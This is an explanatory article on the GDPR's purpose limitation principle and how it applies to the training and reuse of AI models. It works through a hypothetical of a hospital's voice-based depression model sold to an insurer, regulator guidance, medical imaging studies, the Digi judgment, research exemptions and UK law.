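# Purpose limitation and the reuse of trained AI models for unforeseen tasks

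## Purpose limitation and how trained models come to be reused

Purpose limitation is a principle of data protection law. An organisation that collects information about people must decide at the outset what the information is for, and may not later use it in a way incompatible with that purpose. The principle dates from the 1970s, when lawmakers had files and databases in mind. Machine learning has since added a trained model between the information and its use. A model retains patterns from the data, and its owner can copy it, sell it or adapt it to other work long after deleting the data. European data protection law only partly settles whether the purpose attached to the data also applies to the model.

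### The rule and what it is for

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), has applied since May 2018. Article 5(1)(b) allows organisations to collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and forbids them to process the data further "in a manner that is incompatible with those purposes". Further processing for archiving in the public interest, for scientific or historical research or for statistics does not count as incompatible, provided the organisation applies the safeguards that Article 89 requires. The United Kingdom kept the regulation when it left the EU and has since changed the wording of Article 5(1)(b) to mention data collected "from the data subject or otherwise" and further processing "by or on behalf of a controller", but the core of the provision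 is the same.

*Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (2021) separates two duties in this sentence, purpose specification and compatible use. The Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* (2013) explains both. The Working Party was the EU's advisory body on data protection under the 1995 directive, which the GDPR replaced. The wording of the principle has barely changed since. The opinion treats a purpose as specified if the organisation defines it closely enough to show which processing it covers and which safeguards that processing needs. The purpose is explicit if the organisation states it clearly and openly, and legitimate if it complies with the law in general, including anti-discrimination law.

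The duty of compatible use is looser. A new purpose can be compatible with the original one, and Article 6(4) of the GDPR lists five factors for judging whether it is, including the link between the two purposes.

The Working Party's first reason for purpose limitation is predictability. People who hand over data usually have an idea of what will happen to it, and they can object or ask for deletion only if that idea is roughly right. The rule limits what the opinion calls "mission creep". Other duties in data protection law also depend on the stated purpose. Nobody can tell whether a hospital needs a patient's home address, or how many years it should keep a recording, without knowing what the hospital wants them for. The GDPR therefore ties both the amount of data and the storage period to what the purposes require.

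Supervisory authorities can also hold an organisation to its stated purposes, because the organisation must document them and an inspector can compare them with what it actually does. The Working Party adds that the real purpose counts in this comparison, even if the organisation gives a different one in its privacy notice.

In practice the principle is weaker than this suggests. In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier (2024) call it "rather toothless". They point out that organisations judge for themselves whether their reuse of data is compatible with the original purpose, by criteria that the two consider insubstantial. Each reuse has only to be compatible with that purpose, not identical to it, so data that passes through several organisations can end up being used for something very different.

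### From a 1973 report to the GDPR

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier trace purpose limitation to the Fair Information Practice Principles, which an advisory committee to the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) drew up in 1973. The committee was asked to study the effects of keeping computer records about people, including the Social Security number's drift towards an all-purpose identifier. Most of its members probably felt no urgency at first, but they changed their minds after hearing more than 100 witnesses. HEW's *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens* (1973) concluded that record-keeping systems could affect people much more easily than people could affect the systems.

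The committee proposed a federal code based on five principles. No record system should be secret. People should be able to find out what a record contains and how an organisation uses it, and to correct it. Organisations should make sure that their data is reliable and guard against its misuse. The remaining principle, a precursor of purpose limitation, was that a person must be able to stop information "that was obtained for one purpose" from being used for other purposes without consent. This is stricter than the modern European rule because it would require the person's agreement to every change of purpose, with no exception for compatible purposes.

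*The European Union general data protection regulation* (Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2019) recounts that the United States applied the principles in earnest only to government records, through the Privacy Act of 1974, and to credit reporting. Europe extended them to nearly all organisations, public and private. The idea had European roots too. The Working Party cites a Council of Europe resolution, also from 1973, that barred private databanks from using information for new purposes without "appropriate authorisation". The OECD's privacy guidelines of 1980 and the Council of Europe's Convention 108, opened for signature in 1981, introduced the softer notion of incompatibility. The directive of 1995 added the word "explicit", and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights now requires organisations to process personal data "fairly for specified purposes".

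### Patients, a hospital and an insurer

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier use a hypothetical case to show how trained models affect this rule. A clinical research group at a public university hospital wants to predict psychiatric diagnoses from a person's voice. Patients volunteer recordings and medical records because the project could improve diagnosis and treatment. The group trains a model that detects a disposition to depression or an anxiety disorder from speech. The hospital then sells or gives the model to an insurance company, which runs it on callers to its telephone line and uses the results to assess the risk of insuring them.

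The case is invented, but detecting psychiatric disorders from speech is an active research field with commercial applications. In *AI models*, an interview with the German technology news site Heise, Mühlhoff said that personnel managers are already looking for such systems to use on job applicants.

Legally, the recordings are personal data, meaning information that relates to an identified or identifiable living person. Hoofnagle and colleagues count IP addresses and tracking cookies as personal data too, and they note that practically anything an organisation can do with such data, from collecting to erasing it, is "processing". The hospital is the controller of the recordings because it decides why and how to process them. A cloud company that only stores them on the hospital's instructions is a processor. The insurer is the controller of what it records on its own telephone line.

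Article 9 of the GDPR lists health information among its special categories of data, along with information about matters such as ethnic origin, political opinions and sexual orientation. It prohibits processing such data, with exceptions that include explicit consent, medical care, and research based on national or EU law. Inferences from ordinary data can also fall into these categories. A recorded call about a policy may contain nothing medical, but an estimate that the caller is depressed is health information. *Algorithms that Remember* (2018) notes that drawing such inferences with machine learning needs its own lawful basis, usually a more demanding one.

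A lawful basis, also called a legal basis, is the reason the law permits personal data to be processed. Article 6(1) of the GDPR lists six. With consent, the person whose data it is agrees to one or more specific purposes. With legitimate interests, a controller relies on its own interests or someone else's, provided the person's interests and rights do not outweigh them. Public authorities cannot use this basis for their official tasks. With public task, the controller does something in the public interest that the law entrusts to it, as a public hospital or a statistics office might. The other three cover contracts, legal obligations and the protection of someone's life.

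The Working Party insists that the legal basis and the purpose are "separate and cumulative requirements". Suppose the hospital holds valid consent to study depression in its patients' recordings, and its finance office wants to use the same recordings to identify debtors who are likely to pay. The consent does not cover this use. Nor can the finance office rely on a legitimate interest in collecting debts, because the purpose would still be incompatible with the one for which the patients were recorded. Under Article 6(4), the hospital can avoid the question of compatibility only by obtaining fresh consent or by relying on a law that specifically allows the new use.

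The GDPR's purpose limitation rule applies only to personal data. Hospitals often replace names with code numbers and keep the list that connects the two somewhere else. This pseudonymised data is still personal data for the hospital, which can use the list to restore the names. Data is anonymous, and therefore outside the GDPR, only when nobody can trace it to a person by any means reasonably likely to be used. In the Heise interview, Mühlhoff concluded that anonymising data can increase the danger of misuse, because precise rules govern the data up to that moment and almost none afterwards.

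The definition of personal data is also under negotiation. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that data should not necessarily count as personal just because someone could use it to identify an individual. This would have narrowed the reach of purpose limitation without changing Article 5(1)(b). In October 2026, as White (2026) reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the member states agreed to keep the existing definition. Final talks could begin only once the European Parliament had settled its own position.

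### How a model is made and passed on

To train the depression model, the research group assembles recordings and labels each one with the speaker's diagnosis. Software feeds a recording to the model, compares the model's prediction with the diagnosis, and slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model to make its next prediction closer. After many rounds, the model can use these numbers, called weights, to estimate depression from features of a voice. The weights are stored in a file, so the model will work exactly as before even if the group deletes every recording.

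Training a model on personal data is processing. According to *Algorithms that Remember*, the controller needs a legal basis for it, should tell people that it intends to train a model, and must usually respect their right to object or to withdraw consent. However, under Article 7(3) of the GDPR, withdrawing consent does not make earlier processing unlawful.

A finished model can reach other people by two routes. The developer may release the weights, publicly or to a single buyer, and whoever receives them can run the model on their own machines and copy it further. Or the developer may keep the weights and offer hosted access, so that customers send in a recording and get back a score. With hosted access, the developer can watch for uses it dislikes and cut a customer off. It has no such control over weights it has released.

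The recipient of the weights can modify the model. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a much smaller dataset, to suit a new task. For example, the insurer might adjust the hospital's model to the sound quality of telephone lines. The insurer could also build the model into a larger system for pricing policies. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier observe that the estimate of a caller's mental health might then never appear on a screen or in a file, though it would still affect the result. In the last stage, use, the model produces an output about someone new.

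A model therefore differs from a leaked or resold database, which exposes the people whose data it contains. Whoever holds the hospital's model can estimate depression in anyone whose voice they can record. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier regard possession of such a model as a form of power over other people, even before anyone runs it.

### Where a purpose could bind

The hospital's stated purpose, better psychiatric care, could in principle restrict the data, the model or the use.

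Article 5(1)(b) already restricts the use of the data. While the recordings remain identifiable, the hospital may not give them to the insurer to price its policies. But Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier assume that the hospital has anonymized the dataset, in which case the insurer could obtain it and train its own model. Anonymity is a strong assumption for speech, since a voice can itself reveal who is speaking.

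Restricting the model would mean binding anyone who obtains its weights to the original purpose. The GDPR does this only if the weights count as personal data, which is disputed. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier assume that the group trained the model in a way that makes its weights anonymous, in which case data protection law does not prevent the sale. The hospital could restrict reuse by contract, but it has no duty to do so, and the contract would not by itself bind someone who later obtained a copy from the insurer. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want legislation to fill this gap with a purpose limitation for models.

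The GDPR applies again in full when the insurer uses the model, because the caller's voice and the estimate of the caller's health are both personal data. But the relevant purpose is now the insurer's, and it can state that it records calls to assess risk and ask for explicit consent. Article 5(1)(b) does not require it to consider why psychiatric patients gave their voices to a hospital. Callers have some protection under Article 7(4), which gives great weight, in judging whether consent is free, to whether a company has made a contract depend on consent to processing that the contract does not need. A caller could argue that an insurance policy does not need voice analysis. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier doubt that such rights achieve much, since applicants who refuse may get no policy, and breaches are hard to prove and seldom reach a court.

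Enforcement is only part of the problem, because the patients and the callers are different people. Purpose limitation gives control to the people whose data an organisation collects, on the assumption that they are also the people misuse would hurt. Here the patients knew the purpose and chose whether to take part, but the consequences fall on callers who had no say in the making of the model and may never have been to the hospital.

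Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier argue that people who volunteer data for the common good reasonably expect it to be used only for that purpose, even when the law no longer treats the data as theirs. They also argue that fewer people will volunteer if hospitals don't meet this expectation.

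## What counts as a purpose when a model can do many things

The hospital in Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's example collected recordings to improve psychiatric care, and used them to train a model that estimates depression from a voice. Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR regulates the aim, but does not mention the task the hospital gave the model or anything else the model may be able to do. Much of the dispute over purpose limitation and AI is about how the aim, the task and the model's other capabilities relate.

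### Purpose, task and capability

A purpose is the aim for which a person or organisation processes data. A task is a defined job for a model, which a developer can describe by its input and desired output, such as a recording and an estimated diagnosis. A capability is something a model can do, whether or not anyone intended it.

The insurer gives the hospital's model the same task as the hospital did, but for a different purpose. The hospital could also serve its own purpose through a different task, such as turning interviews with patients into written notes. A model can also have capabilities for which nobody has set a task or purpose. For example, a model that separates depressed from healthy speakers may pick up signs of age or accent because these happen to differ between the two groups. Someone who holds the weights could then use those signs, although the research group never asked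 for them.

The gap between a developer's purpose and a model's abilities is widest in general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and which companies build into many products. Developers train a large language model mostly on a single task, predicting the next piece of a text. Their purpose may be to sell an assistant for office work, but the finished model can also translate, write computer code and answer medical questions.

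Purpose also differs from interest. In *Relying on the legal basis of legitimate interests*, the CNIL, France's data protection authority, defines the purpose as the specific reason for processing data and the interest as the broader benefit an organisation hopes to gain. For example, a company's purpose might be to recommend products to existing customers, and its interest to increase sales.

A technique is not a purpose either. Funta and Kohlenz (2026), in *Purpose limitation and machine learning under the GDPR*, argue that a shop does not acquire a new purpose merely by changing its technical means, but does if it trains a recommendation system on addresses collected for deliveries, even though the data is the same. They doubt that "machine learning" can be a purpose at all, because engineers treat it as a neutral method and customers who read the phrase in a privacy notice cannot foresee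 what will happen to their data.

### How specific a stated purpose must be

Regulators still start from the Article 29 Working Party's test, under which a stated purpose must make clear which processing it covers. In its 2013 opinion, the Working Party wrote that phrases such as "improving users' experience", "marketing purposes", "IT-security purposes" and "future research" usually fail this test without further detail.

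How precisely an organisation must describe its purpose depends on the context. A boutique that posts a paper catalogue to its 200 customers can describe its purpose in a sentence. A retailer that analyses the behaviour of customers all over Europe to personalise its offers must also disclose the criteria by which it profiles them. Organisations may group related operations under one overall purpose, but the Working Party warned them against using a single broad purpose to justify processing that is only remotely related to it. An organisation that states its purpose vaguely is still limited to the purpose that can be reconstructed from the facts and from what people could reasonably expect.

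The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, replaced the Working Party in 2018. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) deals mainly with anonymity and legitimate interests, but one paragraph applies the older test to AI models. The EDPB accepts that developers cannot always determine early on what a model will be used for. It argues that even at that stage they should know something about the context, and that authorities should expect them to explain how that context informs the purpose. The explanation may include the type of model, its expected functions, whether the developer will use it internally or sell it, and whether it is mainly for research or commerce.

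Under this standard, a hospital would have to include the sale of its depression model in its account of the purpose only if it had planned the sale before training. The same limit applies to the model's abilities, because a developer can list only the functions it expects.

According to the CNIL, if a developer builds a system for one known use, the purpose of development follows from the purpose of that use. Its example is an organisation that photographs trains with passengers on board to train software that measures crowding. For a general-purpose system, the developer must state the type of system and list the technically feasible capabilities it can reasonably foresee. "Development of a generative AI model" is not an acceptable purpose because it names no capabilities. An acceptable purpose is the development of a large language model able to answer questions, generate text and code,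 translate, summarise, correct and classify text, and analyse sentiment.

The CNIL also recommends, but does not require, that developers name the foreseeable capabilities that carry the most risk, the conditions of use, and any functions they have excluded by design. For instance, a developer might design an object-recognition system that is too slow to work in real time, or one that reports only the categories on a fixed list.

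The UK's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), puts more weight on separating the stages of a model's life. The ICO's *Generative AI second call for evidence* distinguishes the purposes of collecting data from the web, training a model, and developing an application based on it. An organisation that does all three must still document each purpose separately. The ICO expects developers to have difficulty if they state their purpose as "processing data for the purpose of developing a generative AI model", because they could not show from so broad a statement why they need particular personal data. It concedes that purposes are harder to define early on, but says developers should still consider what kinds of deployment could result and what functions the model will have.

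Of the 16 respondents who used the consultation survey, 12 agreed with the ICO's analysis. The wider responses, summarised in the ICO's *Response to the consultation series on generative AI* (2024), were more divided on how to state a purpose for training. Developers and some law firms argued that open-ended later uses make it hard to give an explicit purpose, and some civil society groups thought it impossible. Financial firms that use other companies' models worried that purposes fixed during development would restrict the uses they could choose. Trade bodies objected that development and deployment run in cycles, as when a model continues to learn in use, and that detailed purposes could reveal trade secrets. Respondents of all kinds asked for examples of a sufficiently specific purpose. The ICO said it would consider the request but kept its position.

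The ICO revised its *Principle (b): Purpose limitation* in March 2026 after a change in the law. It still requires organisations to be clear about their purposes from the start, and they should check regularly that these have not drifted. More detailed guidance is due because regulations in force since May 2026 require the Information Commissioner to prepare a code of practice on AI, according to Digital Watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force*. In October the regulator set out expectations for developers of generative models, which Jameson, in *Mind the gap*, found broadly in line with EU guidance.

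### The argument that no stated purpose is enough

Those who think that general-purpose models cannot satisfy the principle at all can put their case as follows.

1. An organisation must fix its purpose before it collects personal data.
2. Nobody can know, before training, everything that a general-purpose model will be able to do.
3. A stated purpose covers a model only if it covers what the model can do.
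4. Therefore no purpose stated in time can cover a general-purpose model.

Regulators agree about the timing and accept much of the claim about unknown abilities. The CNIL recognises in *Artificial intelligence* that a developer cannot define all future applications at the training stage, and Funta and Kohlenz write that nobody can fully determine the results of machine learning in advance. But a developer usually knows a good deal about what a model will do. A company that has already trained several language models can expect the next one to translate and summarise. The argument depends only on the abilities that a competent developer would not have predicted.

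The third premise is the weakest. Article 5(1)(b) concerns the purposes for which an organisation collects data and any later processing for other purposes, and an unused ability is neither a purpose nor processing. The hospital's archived recordings could probably reveal which patients smoke, but the hospital does not break the rule by owning them. On this view, a purpose describes intended use, so the developer of a general-purpose model has to say what it means to do with the model but need not know what else the model can do.

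The obvious objection is that this makes the rule too easy to satisfy. During training, the developer intends to use the data to build a model, so "building a general-purpose model" would be an honest and complete statement of purpose. But it would exclude almost nothing, because almost any personal data could contribute to such a model and almost any use could follow from it. The Working Party rejected "future research" as a purpose because it was similarly vague.

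This reply goes too far in one respect, because the purpose of training does not authorise later uses. Anyone who deploys the model on personal data needs their own purpose, as the insurer does. The EU's AI Act similarly attaches duties to a system's "intended purpose". But a separate purpose at deployment protects the people whose data goes into the model at that point. For the people whose data trained the model, the developer's statement is the only one addressed to them, and they learn very little from it if the stated purpose is "a general-purpose model".

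The CNIL's list of foreseeable capabilities is a compromise between the two positions. It brings abilities into the statement of purpose, but only those that a developer can anticipate. Oddly for a restriction, the CNIL rejects "development of a model to identify a person's age" because the type of model is missing, yet accepts a much broader purpose, a voice recognition model that can identify a speaker and the speaker's language, age and gender. The CNIL's sample lists also end in "etc.", which leaves them open. A developer who foresees more abilities may list more of them, which gives people better information but also widens the developer's purpose.

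A list like this therefore works better as notice than as a limit. People who read that a voice model can identify speakers may object to the use of their recordings. The CNIL's optional advice to name excluded functions comes closer to a limit, because an inspector could compare the exclusions with the finished system.

### Two hard cases from medical imaging

Doctors photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to look for disease. In *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2018) tested whether these photographs also contain information about the heart and circulation. They trained neural networks on images from 284,335 people, about 48,000 of them from UK Biobank, a large British health research project, and about 236,000 from EyePACS, a US screening service for diabetic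 eye disease. They then tested the models on 12,026 other Biobank participants and 999 other EyePACS patients.

In the Biobank group, the age estimates were off by 3.26 years on average. For traits with two possible values, the researchers measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with the trait than to one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. The AUC was 0.97 for sex, 0.71 for smoking, and 0.70 for a major cardiac event, such as a heart attack, within five years. Eye specialists had not known that a retinal photograph reveals a person's sex.

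Poplin's result was surprising because of what the photographs contained, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that a model's abilities are unforeseeable. The researchers chose to predict sex and smoking, and they supplied the correct answers during training. Before training began, they could have written the precise purpose "to find out whether retinal images reveal cardiovascular risk factors", but the people who took the photographs could not have. A clinic screening for diabetic eye disease in 2010 had no reason to think that every image also recorded the patient's sex. The result therefore bears on the moment of collection, and on whether researchers may reuse such images for a purpose that arose later. That question is easier for UK Biobank, which had asked its participants to agree to health research in general, than for the screening patients.

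*A foundation model for generalizable disease detection from retinal images* (Zhou, Chia and colleagues, 2023) describes RETFound, a model trained on 1.6 million unlabelled retinal images to fill in hidden parts of each picture, a task with no medical use. After further training on smaller labelled sets, versions of it could detect eye diseases and help to predict heart failure and heart attacks. The developers had not fixed the full range of later tasks when they started, but they did have a purpose, which was detecting disease. That purpose would exclude setting insurance premiums or identifying people by their eyes, even though it does not specify any capability. Stating a purpose by its field of use seems to work for a model of this kind, but it is much harder for a language model that its developer wants to sell in every field.

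The second experiment concerns an ability that hardly anyone would put in a statement of purpose. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays, CT scans and mammograms in several public and private collections. Radiologists cannot tell a patient's race from such images, but when the models were tested on images from other sources, their AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT and 0.81 for mammograms.

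The researchers could not explain how the models predicted race. Body-mass index predicted it with an AUC of only 0.55, and breast density and disease distribution each reached 0.61. The models still worked on cropped, blurred and noisy images. Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, later traced part of the effect to technical settings, such as how the technician positioned the patient and how software processed the image.

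Gichoya's team, like Poplin's, deliberately trained its models to have this ability. The case is harder because a model that hospitals use to detect pneumonia could learn the same information without anyone intending it. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) examined that possibility in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*. They cautioned that recovering race from a disease model's internal features does not prove that the model uses race in its diagnoses.

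If purpose means intended use, the developer of the pneumonia model has no purpose involving race to declare, since nobody intends to use race. Yet the model might use it anyway and serve Black and white patients unequally as a result. Purpose limitation offers little help with this problem, so the rules on fairness and discrimination have to address it. The CNIL's advice on excluded functions doesn't solve it either. A classifier with a fixed list of lung diseases never outputs a patient's race, but the information may still be in its weights, and somebody with a copy of the model could extract it.

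Under the CNIL's test of reasonable foresight, the answer also changes with time. Few developers of chest X-ray models could have foreseen in 2018 that their systems might detect race, but anyone in the field has been able to foresee it since 2022. The list a developer must draw up grows as research is published, and a statement that was adequate when the developer collected the data may look incomplete a few years later.

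To check a model for this ability, the developer also needs to know the patients' race. The EDPB accepts that a developer may process personal data to avoid bias if it clearly identifies this within its purpose and if other data, such as synthetic data, would not be adequate. Race is also a special category under Article 9, so the developer needs an exception there as well. A developer that leaves the check out of its original statement of purpose may later lack the data to do it.

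### Making the principle work

Some writers have concluded that the law should drop purpose limitation. *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems*, by the computer scientist Asia Biega and the legal scholar Michèle Finck, quotes several of them. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Yann Padova wrote that big data can reach its potential only if organisations collect data on an unprecedented scale and reuse it repeatedly. Lokke Moerel and Corien Prins held that social and technological change would force lawmakers to abandon the principle.

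Biega and Finck disagree, arguing that systems that build profiles of people, personalise services or make decisions could use much less data than they do. Much of their evidence concerns diminishing returns. In a 2008 study of personalised search, Andreas Krause and Eric Horvitz found that each additional kind of information about users improved the results less than the one before. Other researchers have since reported the same pattern in translation, image recognition and language modelling. Simulations by Biega and others showed that a service could shuffle search queries or product ratings between its users' profiles and still personalise well. Discarding old data also sometimes does little harm. Divya Shanmugam and colleagues designed a method that forecasts how much a system would gain from more data, so that its operator knows when to stop collecting.

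Biega and Finck also concede that the principles have drawbacks. Using less data can make a service noticeably worse for some individuals or demographic groups even when average accuracy barely changes. Removing sensitive attributes makes it harder to check a system for unfairness, a difficulty that a developer worried about race in X-rays would face. The main obstacles they identify are a lack of concrete guidance and of ways to measure compliance, conflicts between minimisation and fairness, the expense of removing personal data from trained models, and weak enforcement.

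Their experiments bear more directly on data minimisation than on purpose limitation. They show how little data a service needs once it has a purpose, but provide less evidence about how narrow that purpose must be. Even when returns diminish, a company that profits from a small improvement has a reason to go on collecting data. But the findings weaken the claim that useful systems require unlimited data or data collected without a purpose fixed beforehand.

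It is less certain how far the result extends to general-purpose models. A search company can show when more browsing history stops improving its rankings, because it can measure ranking quality. A developer whose language model performs the CNIL's long list of functions has no such single measure. Old forum posts may not improve the model's translations but may still help it analyse sentiment, so the developer can defend almost any text as necessary for something on the list.

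## When data collected for one purpose may be used to train a model

Developers often want to train models on data that someone collected years earlier for another reason. The GDPR lets an organisation reuse personal data for a new purpose if the people concerned consent, an EU or national law specifically permits the reuse, or the new purpose is compatible with the original one. These rules are in force, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing some of them in a package called the Digital Omnibus, which is still under negotiation. The United Kingdom has already changed its own version of the rules.

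### The five factors

Article 6(4) of the GDPR tells a controller to consider the following when it judges whether a new purpose is compatible:

- any link between the original purpose and the new one
- the context in which it collected the data, in particular its relationship with the people concerned
- the nature of the data, especially whether it belongs to a special category such as health information
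- the possible consequences of the reuse for those people
- safeguards, such as encryption or pseudonymisation

The list of factors in Article 6(4) is open and unranked. The Article 29 Working Party thought that strong safeguards could partly make up for a weak link between the purposes. The controller carries out the test itself and must be able to defend the result if an authority asks.

A controller that passes the test must still tell people about the new purpose before the reuse begins. Article 13(3) applies when the controller collected the data from the people themselves, and Article 14(4) when it obtained the data elsewhere. The notice gives people time to object or withdraw their consent. Article 14 lets a controller skip the notice if informing people would take disproportionate effort, particularly in research, but Article 13 has no such exception. A hospital that recorded its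 own patients must inform all of them, while a clinic that received the recordings from the hospital might not have to.

The law is less clear on whether a compatible reuse needs its own legal basis. Recital 50, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, states that the legal basis for the original collection is enough. Even so, a controller reusing health data also needs an Article 9 exception, and a patient's explicit consent to one project does not extend to another.

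### The Digi judgment

The EU Court of Justice applied the test in case C-77/21, which concerned Digi, a Hungarian internet and television provider. In April 2018, after a server fault, Digi copied the personal data of about a third of its private customers into a test database. Its engineers fixed the fault but did not delete the copy. In September 2019 an ethical hacker gained access to the data of around 322,000 people and told the company. Hungary's data protection authority fined Digi 100 million forints, about €248,000. Digi challenged the decision in a Budapest court, which asked the Court of Justice how to interpret the law.

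In October 2022, the Court of Justice treated the copying as further processing, although the data had never left the company's control. It concluded from the five factors that there must be a concrete, logical and sufficiently close link between the two purposes, so that the reuse does not depart from customers' legitimate expectations. Digi had collected the data to conclude and carry out subscription contracts. The judges saw a link between that purpose and the tests, because errors in a customer database can disrupt the service that customers pay for. They left the final assessment to the Budapest court but held that Digi could not keep the copy for longer than the tests and corrections required.

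The case did not involve machine learning, but a training set is also a copy made for a new purpose. If Digi had used its customers' fault reports to train a model that detects faults in its own network, the link with the contracts would have been about as close as in the real case. The link would have been much weaker if Digi had used the reports to train a chatbot for sale to other companies, since its customers' service would run just as well without the chatbot. Either way, Digi would need a reason to keep the training set after finishing and checking the model. Developers cannot assume that the possibility of training a new version is reason enough.

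### Three requests for the hospital's recordings

The hospital in Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's example shows how the factors apply to sensitive data. We assume that it still holds the recordings and diagnoses under code numbers, and that the patients agreed to a single project to improve psychiatric care. It now receives three requests. A second clinic wants to train a tool that distinguishes bipolar disorder from depression, a software company wants to train a general speech model that can transcribe and produce speech, and the insurer wants to train its own model to assess the risk of insuring callers. Handing over the recordings would itself be further processing, so the hospital has to apply the test first.

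The clinic's purpose is closely linked to the hospital's, because it would also use the recordings to improve psychiatric care. The software company's project has little in common with the hospital's except that both need speech. The insurer's model would perform almost the same task as the hospital's, but the Court of Justice looked for a link between purposes, and pricing a policy has little to do with treating a patient.

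The context also favours the clinic. The patients spoke to a hospital that owed them confidentiality, and they volunteered to help others with similar illnesses. Many would expect other psychiatrists to benefit, although some might not want staff at another clinic to hear them. They had no reason to expect that a software company would use their voices, and they may have wanted to hide their illness from organisations such as insurers.

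All three requests are harder to justify because the recordings contain health information and a voice can identify its speaker. Offering to do without the diagnoses would not help the software company much, since everyone in the collection was a psychiatric patient and many probably talked about their symptoms.

The next factor is the consequences for the people whose data it is, here the patients. With the clinic, the main danger is that a speech model might repeat something a patient said or imitate a patient's voice. The insurer could charge patients more or refuse to insure them. If it promised never to apply its model to anyone in the recordings, that would remove most of the direct harm to the patients. It would not reduce the harm to the callers, whom this factor does not cover. The hospital may consider the callers anyway, because the list of factors is open, but Article 6(4) does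 not require it to.

Safeguards can reduce the risk most in the clinic's case. The hospital could let the clinic's researchers work on its own computers, forbid them to identify patients, and require them to delete their working files. It could impose the same conditions on the software company, but the company would still take away a model trained on the patients' voices. Encryption would protect the recordings on their way to the insurer, but the danger is how the insurer intends to use them.

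The clinic's request would therefore probably pass the test, although the hospital would still have to inform the patients and find an Article 9 exception for the health data. The software company's request would probably fail unless it qualified as research. The insurer's request would fail on the link and the context, whatever safeguards it offered.

### Research and statistics

Article 5(1)(b) exempts research, archiving and statistics from the compatibility test as long as the controller applies the safeguards in Article 89. These include using no more data than the research needs and, where possible, working without identifiable data. A European eye clinic that had photographed retinas to screen for diabetes could therefore let researchers look for signs of heart disease in the photographs, even though nobody had thought of this use when they were taken.

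The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, advised in 2020 that researchers should still consider the test's five factors, particularly if they were using data collected for a very different purpose.

The EDPB's draft Guidelines 1/2026, on processing personal data for scientific research, presume that reusing data for research is compatible with the purpose for which it was collected. This presumption does not give researchers permission to process the data, so they also need a legal basis, such as a task in the public interest. The presumption applies only if researchers adopt safeguards. These limit how researchers handle the data, and they protect people in place of a case-by-case compatibility test.

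The draft guidelines also set out what counts as scientific research. In April 2026 the member state chairing the Council of the EU, where EU governments negotiate laws, drew on them to write its own definition. The Council's *Explanatory note accompanying the Presidency compromise text* (2026) lists the principles behind that definition. Researchers should work autonomously and independently, contribute to the public interest and to scientific knowledge, follow a systematic method that meets ethical standards, and produce transparent, verifiable results.

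Developers could also argue that training serves a statistical purpose, because a trained model summarises patterns in data about many people. Recital 162 of the GDPR counts against this argument. It describes the result of statistical work as aggregate data that nobody uses to support measures or decisions about "any particular natural person", whereas the insurer's model supports such decisions about each caller. The recital does not limit this to the people in the original dataset, so unlike the five factors, it would protect the callers as well as the patients. But a recital only guides the interpretation of the articles, and a general speech model may not be intended for decisions about anyone.

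### Whether commercial training is research

The GDPR's articles do not define scientific research. Recital 159 calls for a broad interpretation that includes technological development and privately funded research, so a company can qualify. Whether a project meets the principles in the Council's note depends on how people work and what they do with their results. A company that tests a new way of detecting depression, follows a written protocol and publishes its method and errors would have a good case that its work is research. A company that trains a product on patients' voices and keeps the method and test results secret would struggle to show that others could verify its work, even if the product were new.

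General-purpose models are harder to classify, because the same company may do both research and commercial development. Its scientists may study how models learn and publish their findings, and its engineers may then use those findings in a large training run for a commercial product. If the whole process counts as research, the company can reuse almost any data it lawfully holds. If only the scientists' experiments count, the final training run must pass the compatibility test like any other reuse.

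The presumption also does not cover what happens after the research. Suppose the hospital trains its depression model as a genuine research project and sells it to the insurer a year later. The sale is not research, but the hospital is selling a model rather than recordings, so whether Article 5(1)(b) applies depends on whether the model itself contains personal data. A broad definition of research can therefore let data into a model that someone later uses for a purpose the test would have excluded.

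### The British version

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added Article 8A to the UK GDPR. The article, which has applied since February 2026, keeps the five factors of the compatibility test and lists purposes that count as compatible without the test. These include research, archiving, statistics, public security, emergencies, crime detection, tax and the protection of vulnerable people. Training a commercial model is not on the list, so a developer has to qualify as a researcher or pass the test.

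The Act makes it easier to qualify by defining scientific research as any research that can reasonably be described as scientific, whether publicly or privately funded and whether commercial or not. The government wanted to give researchers certainty by putting existing guidance into law. Critics in the House of Lords feared that AI companies would use the definition to train products on personal data, and the Lords voted to require that the research be in the public interest. The House of Commons removed that requirement, except for public health studies, where it already applied. Researchers also need not notify people whose data they collected directly if doing so would take disproportionate effort.

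The Act is stricter about data that an organisation collected on the basis of consent. Reusing such data for a new purpose normally requires fresh consent, even for research. This would give the psychiatric patients more control than the GDPR does if their data had been collected on that basis. But British universities and hospitals usually ask patients to agree to take part in a study while relying on their public task as the legal basis for processing the data, in which case the stricter rule does not apply.

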